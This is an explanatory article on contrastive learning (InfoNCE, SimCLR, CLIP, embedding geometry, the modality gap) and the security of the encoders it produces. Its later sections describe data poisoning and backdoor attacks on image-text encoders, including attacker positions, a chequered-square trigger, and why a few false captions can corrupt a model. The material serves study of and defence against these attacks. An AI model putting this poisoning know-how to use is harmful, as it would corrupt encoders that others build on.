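# Contrastive learning and the security of the representations it produces

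## Contrastive encoders and the ways they are attacked

Contrastive learning trains a neural network, called an encoder, to turn each input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The list usually has several hundred numbers, and training places the embeddings of matching inputs close together and the rest further apart. Nobody has to label the inputs, so an encoder can train on hundreds of millions of images straight from the web, and the result is general enough that people use one encoder for many jobs, from image search to the picture input of a chatbot. Using web data and reusing encoders also create security problems, because strangers supply the training data and a fault in the encoder carries over to whatever people build on it.

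Suppose the training set contains a photograph of a dog on a beach. A program takes two random crops of it, one showing the dog's head and some sand, the other its back and a strip of sea, and slightly shifts the colours of each. Random changes like these are called augmentations. The two crops form a positive pair, and training pulls their embeddings together. Each crop also forms negative pairs with crops of the other photographs in the batch, and training pushes those embeddings apart, even if another photograph also shows a dog. The encoder gets good at this by responding to what two crops of the same photograph have in common, which is mostly the subject. This is called self-supervision because the training signal comes from the data itself, without human labels.

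Suppose the photograph came from a web page with the caption "Bella's first trip to the seaside". We can then train two encoders together, one for images and one for text, with outputs of the same length. The photograph and its caption are the positive pair, and the photograph with a caption from a different photograph is a negative pair. After training, images and sentences are represented in the same space, so a program can compare them directly.

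"Close" here nearly always means high cosine similarity, which is calculated by scaling both embeddings to length 1, multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. The result is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. What counts as a high value depends on the encoder. In one image-text model trained for *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), two random images typically had a similarity of around 0.1, and the chance that two images belonged to the same class rose exponentially with their similarity.

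### From face verification to CLIP

The pull-and-push idea is older than its self-supervised form. In 2005, *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*, by Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun, presented a method for telling whether two photographs show the same person, including people absent from the training set. The method trains a Siamese network, two copies of one network with the same weights, to shrink the distance between photographs of one person and enlarge the distance between photographs of different people. The paper also explains that pulling alone fails because a network can bring every matching pair to distance zero by giving the same output for every face. The pushing term prevents this. Forming the pairs still required labels identifying the person in each photograph.

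Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, replaced labels with pairs taken from the order of the data in time. Their network summarises a speech recording up to some moment, then has to pick the true continuation from a set of decoys. A simple classifier trained on the resulting vectors identified which of 251 people was speaking 97.4% of the time, compared with 98.5% for a network trained on labels from start to finish. The gap was wider for individual speech sounds, at 64.6% against 74.6%. Their loss, which they named InfoNCE, is still the standard one. Roughly, it is small when an example is far more similar to its true partner than to the decoys.

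*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) popularised the two-crops recipe with a method called SimCLR. With a batch of 8,192 images, each crop had one partner and 16,382 negatives. A linear classifier on the frozen encoder reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes of photograph, which matched a standard network trained with labels. Cropping alone gave poor embeddings. Chen and colleagues suspected that the network could match crops of the same photograph by their shared colour palette and ignore the objects. Randomly recolouring the crops largely prevented this. A contrastive encoder will use any feature that makes positive pairs easy to match, which can include a pattern that an attacker plants in the data.

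A year later, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million image-caption pairs whose text contained at least one of 500,000 search terms, with at most 20,000 pairs per term. They first tried to predict the words of each caption, then switched to the easier task of matching captions to images in batches of 32,768 pairs. This made training about four times as efficient as their best word-predicting baseline. Carlini and Terzis started their attack from the observation that manually reviewing data at this scale would defeat the purpose of using web data.

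Image encoders descended from CLIP are now a standard part of multimodal language models, which accept images along with text. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, most of these models use a separately pretrained image encoder. A common choice is SigLIP 2, which was trained on 40 billion image-text samples. *Firebolt-VL* (2026) describes a small multimodal model that uses the original SigLIP, which replaces CLIP's softmax loss with a sigmoid-based one. SigLIP turns the image into a grid of embeddings, and another module merges them with the text.

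Vision-language models may come to depend less on contrastively pretrained encoders. Kimi K3 trains its image encoder from scratch together with the language model, and Gemma 4 has no image encoder. Brown and colleagues compared joint training from scratch with contrastive pretraining, using the same total compute and the same images, and found that the resulting models answered questions about pictures equally well. This doesn't rule out an advantage for released encoders trained on far more data. Search and zero-shot labelling still rely on contrastive encoders because both need images and text in one shared space.

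### What people do with a finished encoder

A linear probe is the easiest way to get a custom classifier. The user freezes the encoder, runs a modest set of labelled images through it and trains a linear classifier on the embeddings. A clinic with two thousand labelled scans could do this in minutes. Researchers also use the probe's accuracy as a rough measure of the encoder's quality. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) paired 70 image encoders with three language models and found that probe accuracy only moderately predicted how the combined models ranked, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.59.

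Zero-shot classification uses an image-text encoder and needs no labelled images. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a cat.", embeds the sentences, and gives each image the class whose sentence is nearest. Full sentences work better than bare class names, partly because training captions are rarely a single word and partly because a name like "crane" is ambiguous. CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images, though it did badly at counting objects, classifying satellite images and detecting tumours. Radford and colleagues point out that this method is mathematically a linear classifier whose weights are generated by the text encoder. Tampering with either the text encoder or the image encoder can therefore cause misclassification.

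In nearest-neighbour search, the operator embeds every item of a collection once and stores the vectors in an index. The system then embeds each query and returns the items whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it. The query can be a sentence and the items photographs. The search has no classes and no training step, so anything that gets into the index can be returned as an answer.

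These systems receive only the embedding, so if the encoder puts an image in the wrong place, the later stages have no pixels from which to correct it. A multimodal language model may have the same problem. Yang and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen through both of their training stages and adjusted only the language model and the connecting layer, which leaves any defect in the encoder unchanged. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026), a review of this literature, treats the spread of encoder defects across tasks as one of the main reasons to worry about contrastive encoders in particular. But a defect doesn't affect every task equally. Carlini and Terzis found that hidden behaviour could work against a zero-shot classifier and fail against a linear probe on the same encoder, and they had no explanation for it. A clean result in one use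 of an encoder is therefore weak evidence that another use is safe.

### Four kinds of attack

Two of the attacks install specific misbehaviour during training. Targeted poisoning adds training examples that make the model misclassify one chosen input. For example, an attacker might post copies of a portrait with captions about basketball so that the trained model labels that portrait "basketball". A backdoor makes the model treat any input that contains a certain pattern, the trigger, as the attacker's target. A shop's backdoored image classifier might label every product photograph with a small chequered square in the corner as "toys". In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, the square measured 16 by 16 pixels in images of 224 by 224, less than one percent of the picture.

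Availability poisoning also works through the training data, but it aims to keep the model from learning much that is useful. Some people use it defensively. A photographer who objects to scraping, for example, might add faint noise to every picture in an online portfolio, so that a model trained on the pictures learns the noise instead of the content.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to shift a model's output without any tampering with its training. For example, someone might alter a banned image by amounts too small to see, so that a filter that compares embeddings no longer recognises it. A trigger works because someone deliberately taught the model to respond to it, whereas a perturbation exploits a sensitivity that the model acquired by itself.

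### Where the attacker stands

Which of these a defender should fear depends on what the attacker can reach.

The weakest attacker during training can only add training data. For a model that learns from the web, this is anyone who can post a picture with a caption. Such an attacker can't edit other people's examples, choose the loss or the augmentations, or change the weights directly. Carlini and Terzis also assume that the attacker has no access to any classifier later built on the encoder, or to that classifier's training data. The attacker can therefore only try to move an embedding and hope that the later classifier labels it as intended, which is harder than putting wrong labels directly into a classifier's training set. Even so, a backdoor in their experiments required poisoning only about one in ten thousand examples.

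Federated learning, where several organisations train one encoder without pooling their data, gives an attacker somewhat more opportunity. Kuniyilh and Machacy describe attacks in which a malicious participant submits manipulated model updates. Nobody else can filter that participant's data because nobody else can see it.

Someone who publishes an encoder controls everything about it before release, including the data, the loss and the weights, which they can edit after training. They don't control the downstream user's labelled data, classifier or index. They also have to keep the encoder working well on ordinary inputs, or nobody will adopt it. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker of this kind, whose encoder behaves normally until a trigger appears and then maps the image into the region of a chosen class. In this scenario, the user sees neither the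 training data nor the training process, but can run the encoder on their own inputs and compare its behaviour with that of other public encoders. Much of the work on defence has to start from these two checks.

An attacker in the last position supplies inputs or documents to a running system, for instance by uploading an image to a moderation filter or adding a page to a searchable collection. They can't alter the weights or the training data, but they choose every pixel or word of what they submit. If the system uses a public encoder, they can download it and test their changes before submitting anything. A perturbed upload affects one decision, while a planted document stays in the index and is a possible result for every later query.

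A backdoor attack usually requires two of these positions. A data contributor or publisher installs the backdoor, and then someone has to present the trigger to the running system. Targeted poisoning can skip the second step if the chosen input will reach the system anyway.

### Measuring attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model classifies as the attacker intended, but what is counted depends on the attack. Targeted poisoning has only one attacked input per attempt, so Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and reported the fraction in which the attack worked. A rate of 40% then means that the attack succeeded in 40% of training runs. For backdoors, the rate is usually measured over many test images with the trigger added, so 40% means that the trigger worked on that share of the images, possibly all in the same model.

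Clean accuracy is the accuracy on inputs nobody has tampered with. It is a poor indicator of whether a model has a backdoor. None of the models that Carlini and Terzis poisoned had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than expected, so a buyer who tested only on ordinary images would accept them all. Clean accuracy is still needed to judge defences, because a defence can remove a backdoor by ruining the encoder. In availability poisoning, the drop in clean accuracy is the damage the attacker intends.

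Robust accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on inputs with adversarial perturbations up to a stated maximum size, for example no pixel changed by more than 4 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The figure is meaningless without that size, because any classifier fails if the attacker can replace the whole image. A tester's search can also miss damaging perturbations that a more thorough one would find, so measured robust accuracy is best read as an upper limit on the true value.

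## The contrastive loss step by step, and the space it produces

InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss, measures how well an encoder can match one view of a photograph to another view of the same photograph from among all the other views in the batch. The details of the loss matter for security because they determine which inputs end up close together, and attackers try to influence that placement.

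### One training step

In SimCLR, a step starts with a batch of N photographs. The program augments each one twice, which gives 2N views, and the encoder turns each view into a vector h. In the standard setup of Chen and colleagues, h has 2,048 numbers. A much smaller network, the projection head, then turns h into a vector z of 128 numbers, and the program scales z to length 1. It computes the cosine similarity between every two of the 2N vectors. For a view i with partner j, the loss is

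$$\ell_{ij} = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

where $s_{ik}$ is the cosine similarity between views i and k, and τ is the temperature. The sum runs over all 2N − 1 other views, including the partner. The fraction is a softmax, which turns the similarities into positive shares that add up to 1. If p is the partner's share, the loss is −log p. This is 0 when the partner has the whole share, and it grows without limit as the share approaches 0. The program averages the loss over all 2N views, adjusts the weights of the encoder and the head to lower the average, and moves on to the next batch.

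After training, people throw the projection head away and use h. This looks odd, since training never compares h with anything. But Chen and colleagues found that a linear probe on h was more than ten percentage points more accurate than one on z. They suspected that the head discards whatever the augmentations change, because z should come out the same for both views, while h can still hold that information. To test this, they added random rotations to the augmentations and then trained small classifiers to tell how far an image had been turned. From h the classifier was right 67.6% of the time, and from z 25.6%, where guessing gives 25%. So the vector that people download is one step removed from the vector that the loss acts on. (CLIP has no nonlinear head, because Radford and colleagues saw no benefit from one.)

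Scaling the vectors to length 1 also matters, because otherwise the network can lower the loss just by making them longer, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. When Chen and colleagues left the scaling out, the network picked the right partner more often, about 92% of the time instead of 88%, but the encoder was worse, with probe accuracy falling from 64% to 57%.

### A worked example

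Suppose a view has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its partner, and 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2 with three negatives. To get the shares, we divide each similarity by the temperature, exponentiate the result, and divide by the sum of all four exponentials.

| Compared with | Cosine | Share at temperature 0.5 | Share at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 0.8 | 51.8% | 95.2% |
| Nearest negative | 0.5 | 28.4% | 4.7% |
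| Middle negative | 0.1 | 12.8% | 0.09% |
| Farthest negative | −0.2 | 7.0% | 0.004% |

The loss is about 0.66 (−log 0.518) at temperature 0.5 and about 0.05 at temperature 0.1. Both columns use the same embeddings, so loss values from runs with different temperatures aren't comparable.

The gradient tells us how hard training pulls and pushes. Write $s_+$ for the similarity with the partner and split the logarithm:

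$$\ell = -\frac{s_+}{\tau} + \log \sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $s_+$ is −1/τ. The derivative of the second is p/τ, because differentiating the logarithm of the sum gives back the softmax share, divided by the temperature. Together they give

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_+} = -\frac{1-p}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_k} = \frac{p_k}{\tau} \ \text{ for a negative } k \text{ with share } p_k$$

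So training pulls the partner closer with strength (1 − p)/τ and pushes each negative away in proportion to its share. The negatives' shares add up to 1 − p, so the total push equals the pull. In the example, the pull is 0.96 at temperature 0.5 and 0.48 at temperature 0.1. The nearest negative accounts for 59% of the push at temperature 0.5 and 98% at temperature 0.1.

If the nearest negative's similarity rises to 0.85, above the partner's, the pull becomes 1.2 at temperature 0.5 and 6.2 at temperature 0.1. A low temperature therefore barely adjusts pairs that are already matched by a wide margin, but strongly corrects near-ties and mistakes. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, call this property hardness-awareness, because "hard" negatives are those easily mistaken for the partner.

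### CLIP's version and some relatives

CLIP starts from a batch of N image-caption pairs and computes all N × N similarities between an image and a caption. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write its loss as the average of two InfoNCE losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{e^{x_i \cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_i \cdot y_j/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{T \to I} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{e^{x_i \cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_j \cdot y_i/\tau}}$$

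Here $x_i$ is the embedding of image i and $y_i$ is the embedding of its caption. Both have length 1, so their dot product is their cosine similarity. The left-hand loss trains the model to pick the right caption for an image, and the right-hand loss trains it to pick the right image for a caption. Every comparison is between an image and a text, so the loss pushes two images apart only indirectly, through captions.

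CLIP also learns its temperature during training, starting at 0.07 and ending at 0.01. At 0.01, a negative whose similarity is only 0.05 below the partner's gets less than 1% of the partner's share.

Several well-known methods change one part of this. SigLIP's sigmoid loss classifies each image-caption pair separately as matching or not. SupCon uses class labels, so all images of a class are positives for one another and only images of other classes are negatives. BYOL has no negatives and trains a network to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself for the other view. DINO also uses a slowly updated copy, but trains the network to match the copy's distribution for an image over a set of learned categories.

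The softmax is useful because it automatically concentrates the push on hard negatives. Chen and colleagues compared it with a logistic loss that treats pairs separately. Probe accuracy was 63.9% with the softmax loss and 51.6% with the logistic loss, and picking harder negatives by hand raised the logistic loss's result to 57.9%. But these results come from image-only training in 2020, and the later success of SigLIP suggests that pairwise losses aren't inherently worse.

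### Alignment and uniformity

If pulling and pushing both succeed, partners should sit together and everything else should spread out over the unit sphere. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proposed a measure for each:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{positive pairs}} \, \|f(x)-f(y)\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}} \, e^{-2\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}$$

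Here f(x) is the embedding of x, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and lower is better for both. The general definitions allow other values in place of the 2s. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 × cosine, so an alignment of 0.2 means an average cosine of 0.9 between partners.

The exponential in the uniformity measure is 1 for two embeddings in the same place and nearly 0 for two that are far apart, so the average mostly reflects how many pairs are close together. If all embeddings sit at one point, the measure is 0. If half sit at one point and half at the opposite point, it is −0.69. Embeddings spread evenly around a circle give −1.57, and embeddings spread evenly over a sphere with hundreds of dimensions give almost −4. The average cosine between random pairs would be a poor substitute because it is 0 in all of the last three cases.

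*Shape* (2026) describes an encoder for industrial 3D models, also called Shape, that has an alignment of 0.132 and a uniformity of −3.84. The embeddings of two random objects have an average cosine similarity of 0.002.

Wang and Isola then proved that InfoNCE optimises both properties when the number of negatives, M, goes to infinity. The loss grows with M because there are more candidates to choose from, so they subtract log M first:

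$$\lim_{M\to\infty} \left(\mathcal{L} - \log M\right) = -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\cdot f(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^-)\cdot f(x)/\tau}\right]$$

In the first term, x and y are partners, and the term is smallest exactly when partners always have the same embedding. In the second, x and x⁻ are independent random inputs, and the term is smallest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, provided that some encoder can achieve this. With a finite M, the loss differs from the limit by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√M.

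An encoder trained on a finite dataset can't be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform, and the theorem doesn't imply that it can. Suppose the training set has a million photographs. Perfect alignment would send all crops of a photograph to the same point, leaving at most a million distinct points, which can't cover a sphere evenly. Training therefore has to settle somewhere in between. According to *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), at low temperatures alignment determines the region where training settles, and uniformity acts as a tie-breaker that selects the most spread-out solution there.

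To make the result visible, Wang and Isola used encoders that output only two numbers, so the embeddings lie on a circle when scaled to length 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they compared an untrained encoder, one trained with class labels, and one trained contrastively with 256 negatives at temperature 0.5. The contrastive encoder spread the images most evenly around the circle and placed the two views of an image close together.

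Alignment and uniformity both seem to matter for quality. Across 306 encoders trained on another image set, STL-10, the best ones had good values on both measures. More convincingly, Wang and Isola took an encoder trained at a bad temperature and trained it further. Its accuracy fell when they trained it on alignment or uniformity alone and rose when they trained it on both.

It's less clear that alignment and uniformity should replace InfoNCE as the training loss. Training on them instead raised probe accuracy on STL-10 from 80.5% to 81.2%, but lowered the accuracy of sentence encoders tested on film reviews from 77.5% to 73.8%. In particle physics, *CLEAR* (2026) reports that InfoNCE beat the best mix of the two by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points. Either way, the two measures take little compute and are informative as a check on a finished encoder.

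### How an embedding space collapses

The crudest failure is collapse to a point, where the encoder gives every input the same output, as Chopra and colleagues warned for faces. Wang and Isola caused this collapse by weighting alignment far more than uniformity, and *CLEAR* reports it when training uses alignment alone. Ordinary InfoNCE discourages it, because if all similarities are equal, the partner's share is no larger than any other candidate's. The loss then equals the natural logarithm of the number of candidates, which is about 10.4 for CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs. A loss that stays at that value suggests collapse, or at least an encoder that hasn't started learning.

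Partial collapse is harder to notice. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) describes dimensional collapse as a few dimensions holding most of the variance. An encoder might output 512 numbers but effectively use only 20 directions. Random pairs can still have an average cosine near 0, as on the circle above, and the encoder may still do well on an easy classification task. Embedding a few thousand varied inputs and computing the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix reveals the collapse. These eigenvalues are the variances along the main directions, and in a collapsed space a handful are large and the rest are close to 0.

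Some losses act directly on the variance in each direction. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) analyses one whose uniformity term depends mainly on the sum of the logarithms of these variances. With the total variance fixed, moving a little variance from a high-variance direction to a low-variance one raises that sum, so the optimum has equal variance in every direction.

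### Augmentations

Augmentations determine what the two views of an image still have in common, and therefore what the encoder can use to match them. If they are too weak, the encoder can match the views using a shortcut such as their shared colour palette. When this happens, the network matches views almost perfectly, but a linear probe on it does badly. Chen and colleagues saw this with every augmentation they tried on its own. Making the colour changes eight times stronger raised their probe accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%, so the benefit is probably specific to contrastive training.

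Augmentations can also remove too much. If the program recolours every view at random, colour no longer helps to match them, and the encoder may stop representing it. An encoder that ignores colour can still tell dogs from lorries, but it will struggle to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) cites evidence that some augmentations destroy information about a feature and so hinder the encoder from learning it. A standard benchmark will reveal the loss only if it requires that feature, so users should test the encoder on the distinctions their application depends on.

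### Temperature

Wang and Liu trained encoders at a range of temperatures and measured probe accuracy, uniformity, and the average cosine between images of the same class, which they call tolerance. These are their results for a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Uniformity is defined as above, so more negative values mean more evenly spread representations.

| Temperature | Probe accuracy | Uniformity | Same-class cosine |
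|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 71.5% | −3.92 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 75.1% | −3.69 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 69.0% | −3.32 | 0.43 |
| 1.0 | 63.6% | −3.08 | 0.46 |

At a temperature of 0.07, the embeddings are spread very evenly over the sphere, but images of the same class are hardly closer together than random ones. At 1.0, each class clusters more tightly, but all the embeddings crowd into a smaller part of the sphere. The best results on the four datasets tested came at 0.2 or 0.3.

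A good temperature helps mostly by focusing the loss on negatives that are close enough to cause confusion. As the temperature approaches 0, only the nearest negative counts, and a network that Wang and Liu trained this way learned nothing useful. As the temperature goes to infinity, the loss pushes all negatives equally, however far away they already are, and accuracy on the hundred-class set dropped to 48.1%. When Wang and Liu applied the equal push only to the 4,095 nearest negatives, accuracy recovered to 74.3%.

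No single temperature works everywhere. Chen and colleagues got their best result at 0.1, and CLIP ends up at 0.01. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives one reason, using a simplified case where the partner has similarity C and all negatives have similarity −C. At temperature 0.25, as C approaches 1, the gradient falls to about 0.003 with one negative, but only to about 0.04 with 15. A temperature that suits one batch size can therefore be wrong for another.

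### The number of negatives, and the false ones among them

More negatives make the matching task harder and bring the loss closer to its theoretical limit. In practice, they mainly speed up training. Chen and colleagues found that large batches had a clear advantage in short training runs, but that the gap narrowed or disappeared in longer ones, where each image is compared with many different negatives anyway.

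Some negatives are false because both images belong to the same class. Two different photographs of beagles, for example, still count as a negative pair. With ImageNet's thousand classes and a batch of 8,192 photographs, each crop is compared with around 16 crops of other photographs from its own class. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, one negative in ten is false.

These pairs are few in ImageNet, but they get a disproportionate share of the push because two beagles tend to look alike. If the negative with cosine 0.5 in the worked example shows the same breed, 59% of the push goes to separating the two dogs at temperature 0.5, and 98% at temperature 0.1. The low same-class cosine at temperature 0.07 in the table above shows this effect in a finished encoder. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, blame such spread-out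 classes for the weakness of contrastive encoders against adversarial perturbations.

Wang and Liu point out that the loss contains no information about how different photographs relate. If a space has dogs in one area and lorries in another, swapping one dog with one lorry, along with all the views of each, leaves the loss exactly the same, though the space is now worse for nearly every purpose. Dogs still end up near dogs because neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar-looking inputs and because heavy augmentation makes two dogs harder to tell apart. If poisoned data pushes the network to place one particular dog among the lorries, the loss does not counteract it.

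### The gap between images and captions

In CLIP-type models, image embeddings occupy one region of the sphere and text embeddings another. Liang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 between the two centres in CLIP. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) found that two dimensions are enough to separate image embeddings from text embeddings perfectly. This separation is puzzling because the loss is lowest when each image's embedding coincides with its caption's.

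The gap can survive training because adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the softmax shares unchanged. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0.5 for every image and −0.5 for every caption. It contributes −0.25 to every image-caption similarity, whether or not the pair matches, so the loss creates no pressure to remove it. Chowers and colleagues proved a version of this for models whose embeddings start out as two tight, well-separated clusters. Training first flattens each cluster in the direction of the gap, then aligns images and captions in all other directions, leaving the gap unchanged.

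Liang and colleagues found that an untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two images was 0.99. Each random initialisation gave a different cone, so the embeddings of two encoders with different random weights are already separated before training begins.

But the encoders' different starting positions can't fully explain the gap, since it also appears when they start out together. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a simulation that removed differences in initialisation and data, and there was still a gap at the end of training. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two separate encoders identical starting weights and trained them on two augmented views of the same handwritten digits. At temperature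 0.01, the encoders drifted 0.75 apart. At temperatures of about 0.09 and above, the distance was only around 0.07.

Their explanation is that at a very low temperature the loss is roughly the amount by which the most similar negative exceeds the partner in similarity, divided by the temperature. Because the encoders are imperfect, some negatives will always be more similar than the partner, and dividing by a low temperature makes the loss in those cases very large. The loss falls if all similarities are nearly equal. Two separate encoders can achieve this by moving their embeddings apart, because all the points of a tight cluster lie in nearly the same direction when seen from far away. A single encoder can't do this, since both views pass through the same network.

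Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap to the captions instead. An image contains much more than its caption mentions, and the image encoder has no information about which parts the caption will mention, so the match is never perfect. They trained models on coloured and distorted digits with captions that listed more or fewer of the attributes. With complete captions, training closed even a large initial gap. On a real dataset of about 12 million web images, deleting half or three quarters of each caption widened the gap.

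These accounts overlap, since Mager and colleagues and Schrodi and colleagues both trace the gap to partners that the encoders can't match perfectly because of noise or missing information. The cause is still unsettled, though. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists further candidates, including mismatched pairs and insufficient training, and notes that researchers tested most of them on small numbers of pairs.

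Among 98 image-text models, Schrodi and colleagues found that those with a larger modality gap did slightly better, but only because they tended to be larger models. When they controlled for such factors, a smaller gap went with better performance. But shrinking the gap can also reduce accuracy. When Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at a temperature of 0.7, the gap fell from 0.88 to 0.02 and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 51.9% to 15.5%. They had more success when they drew 1% of the negatives from the same modality, so that images also repel images. This reduced the gap to 0.12 and raised accuracy to 54.0%. With half of the negatives from the same modality, the gap was smaller still, but accuracy fell to 46.3%.

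One can also shift the embeddings of a finished model. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) reports that moving the two centres steadily closer eventually lowered accuracy across ten datasets. Chowers and colleagues avoided this by moving the texts only in directions in which they don't differ from one another, which keeps the ranking of texts for each image the same. Accuracy held, and predictions changed less often when they added random noise to the embeddings. (Random noise is much milder than a perturbation that an attacker has computed.)

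Similarity scores from such a model therefore aren't comparable between different kinds of pairs. A threshold chosen for comparing images with images will be wrong for comparing images with captions, and a search index that contains both images and captions may rank items of the same type as the query higher.

### Whatever positive pairs share

An encoder lowers its loss by representing features that partners share and other items in the batch lack. The formula doesn't require these features to be meaningful. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, tested this with datasets in which they could control several competing features. A few bits of easily learned information shared by both views were enough to suppress the other features, and sometimes to prevent the network from learning them at all. Ten bits can give each of 1,024 photographs a different code,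 so an encoder that detects the code can match most views without using any information about the objects.

You can't tell from the value of the loss that this has happened. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that, for any given feature, an encoder can reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss whether or not it represents that feature. Whether the encoder learns the feature depends on other things, such as how easy the feature is to detect and whether it varies within a batch. If every photograph in a batch shows the same shape, for instance, the encoder can't use shape to find the partner and has to use something else, such as colour.

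With captions, the shared information is whatever the text reliably mentions. Schrodi and colleagues trained five models on their digit images, changing only which property the captions always named. Each model represented that property most strongly, even when it was the thickness of the stroke. Ordinary captions reliably name the main object, and most of the models the researchers tested are more sensitive to objects than to attributes such as colour. This bias depends on how likely a caption is to mention something when the image shows it. Raw word counts don't explain it, because attribute words are more common than object words in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images with captions.

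An attacker can meet that condition with very little data. If a small chequered square appears in a few hundred of a million photographs, and the captions of those photographs always mention a toy, the square predicts its captions more reliably than most real objects predict theirs. Image-only training has no captions to exploit, so the square has to appear in both views of a photograph, which depends on where the random crops fall.

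## Estimating how few poisoned pairs corrupt an image-text encoder

In 2021 Carlini and Terzis measured how many false image-caption pairs it takes to corrupt a CLIP model, and most later estimates start from their numbers. They trained CLIP from scratch, with a ResNet-50 image encoder, on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images. One training run made 30 passes over the data and took about 100 GPU-hours.

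To test targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis picked a random photograph from outside the training set and a random class from the 1,000 in ImageNet. They added copies of the photograph to the training data with captions about that class, then checked whether the trained model's zero-shot classifier assigned the photograph to it. With three added pairs, it did so 40% of the time. If we treat their 32 models as independent trials, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points in either direction.

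A backdoor needs more poisoned pairs, because the encoder must learn to respond to the trigger on any picture. Carlini and Terzis put the chequered square in the corner of many photographs and captioned them all as the target class. With 300 such pairs, the backdoor worked 50% of the time against zero-shot classification. They trained 32 models for each of three poisoning rates, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours in total.

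These numbers were surprisingly low at the time. An earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, where only some training images have labels, had needed to poison 0.1% of the data, a thousand times the proportion of three pairs in 3 million.

### Why a handful of pairs can be enough

A few poisoned pairs can corrupt an encoder largely because the pull between partners, (1 − p)/τ, is strongest when the partner's share p is close to 0. Suppose the temperature is 0.1 and a photograph of a dog has a false caption about basketball. The cosine similarity between them is 0, while another caption in the batch describes the dog correctly and has a similarity of 0.8. The false caption's share is then about 1/(1 + e⁸), or 0.03%, and the pull is almost 10. This is about twenty times the pull in the earlier example of a well-matched pair, which was about 0.5. Training also treats the correct caption as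 a negative and pushes the photograph away from it almost as strongly.

Even if the batch contains no correct caption and all 1,024 captions are equally unrelated to the photograph, the false one gets a share of 1/1,024, so the pull is still about 10. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the pull would be about 100.

The 3 million clean pairs have a far larger total effect on the encoder, but they mostly affect how it represents other images, and none of them specifies where this photograph belongs. Three poisoned pairs seen 30 times each appear in at most 90 of roughly 88,000 training steps, and in those steps the encoder gets a large correction with little to oppose it. The correction shrinks once the encoder has learned the false pair, as it would for any other pair.

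Web data already contains many wrong captions, and training also pulls these strongly towards their images. They do little harm of this kind because they're wrong in different ways. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give a similar analysis of poisoning in *TraceGuard*, where an attack's success depends on how often its pattern occurs and whether the gradients of the poisoned examples reinforce one another.

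### Why varied captions move the image and not the text

CLIP can bring the dog photograph and the basketball caption together in two ways. The image encoder can move the photograph's embedding towards the caption's, or the text encoder can move the caption's embedding towards the photograph's. The loss is equally low either way, but only the first leads a classifier to label the photograph as basketball.

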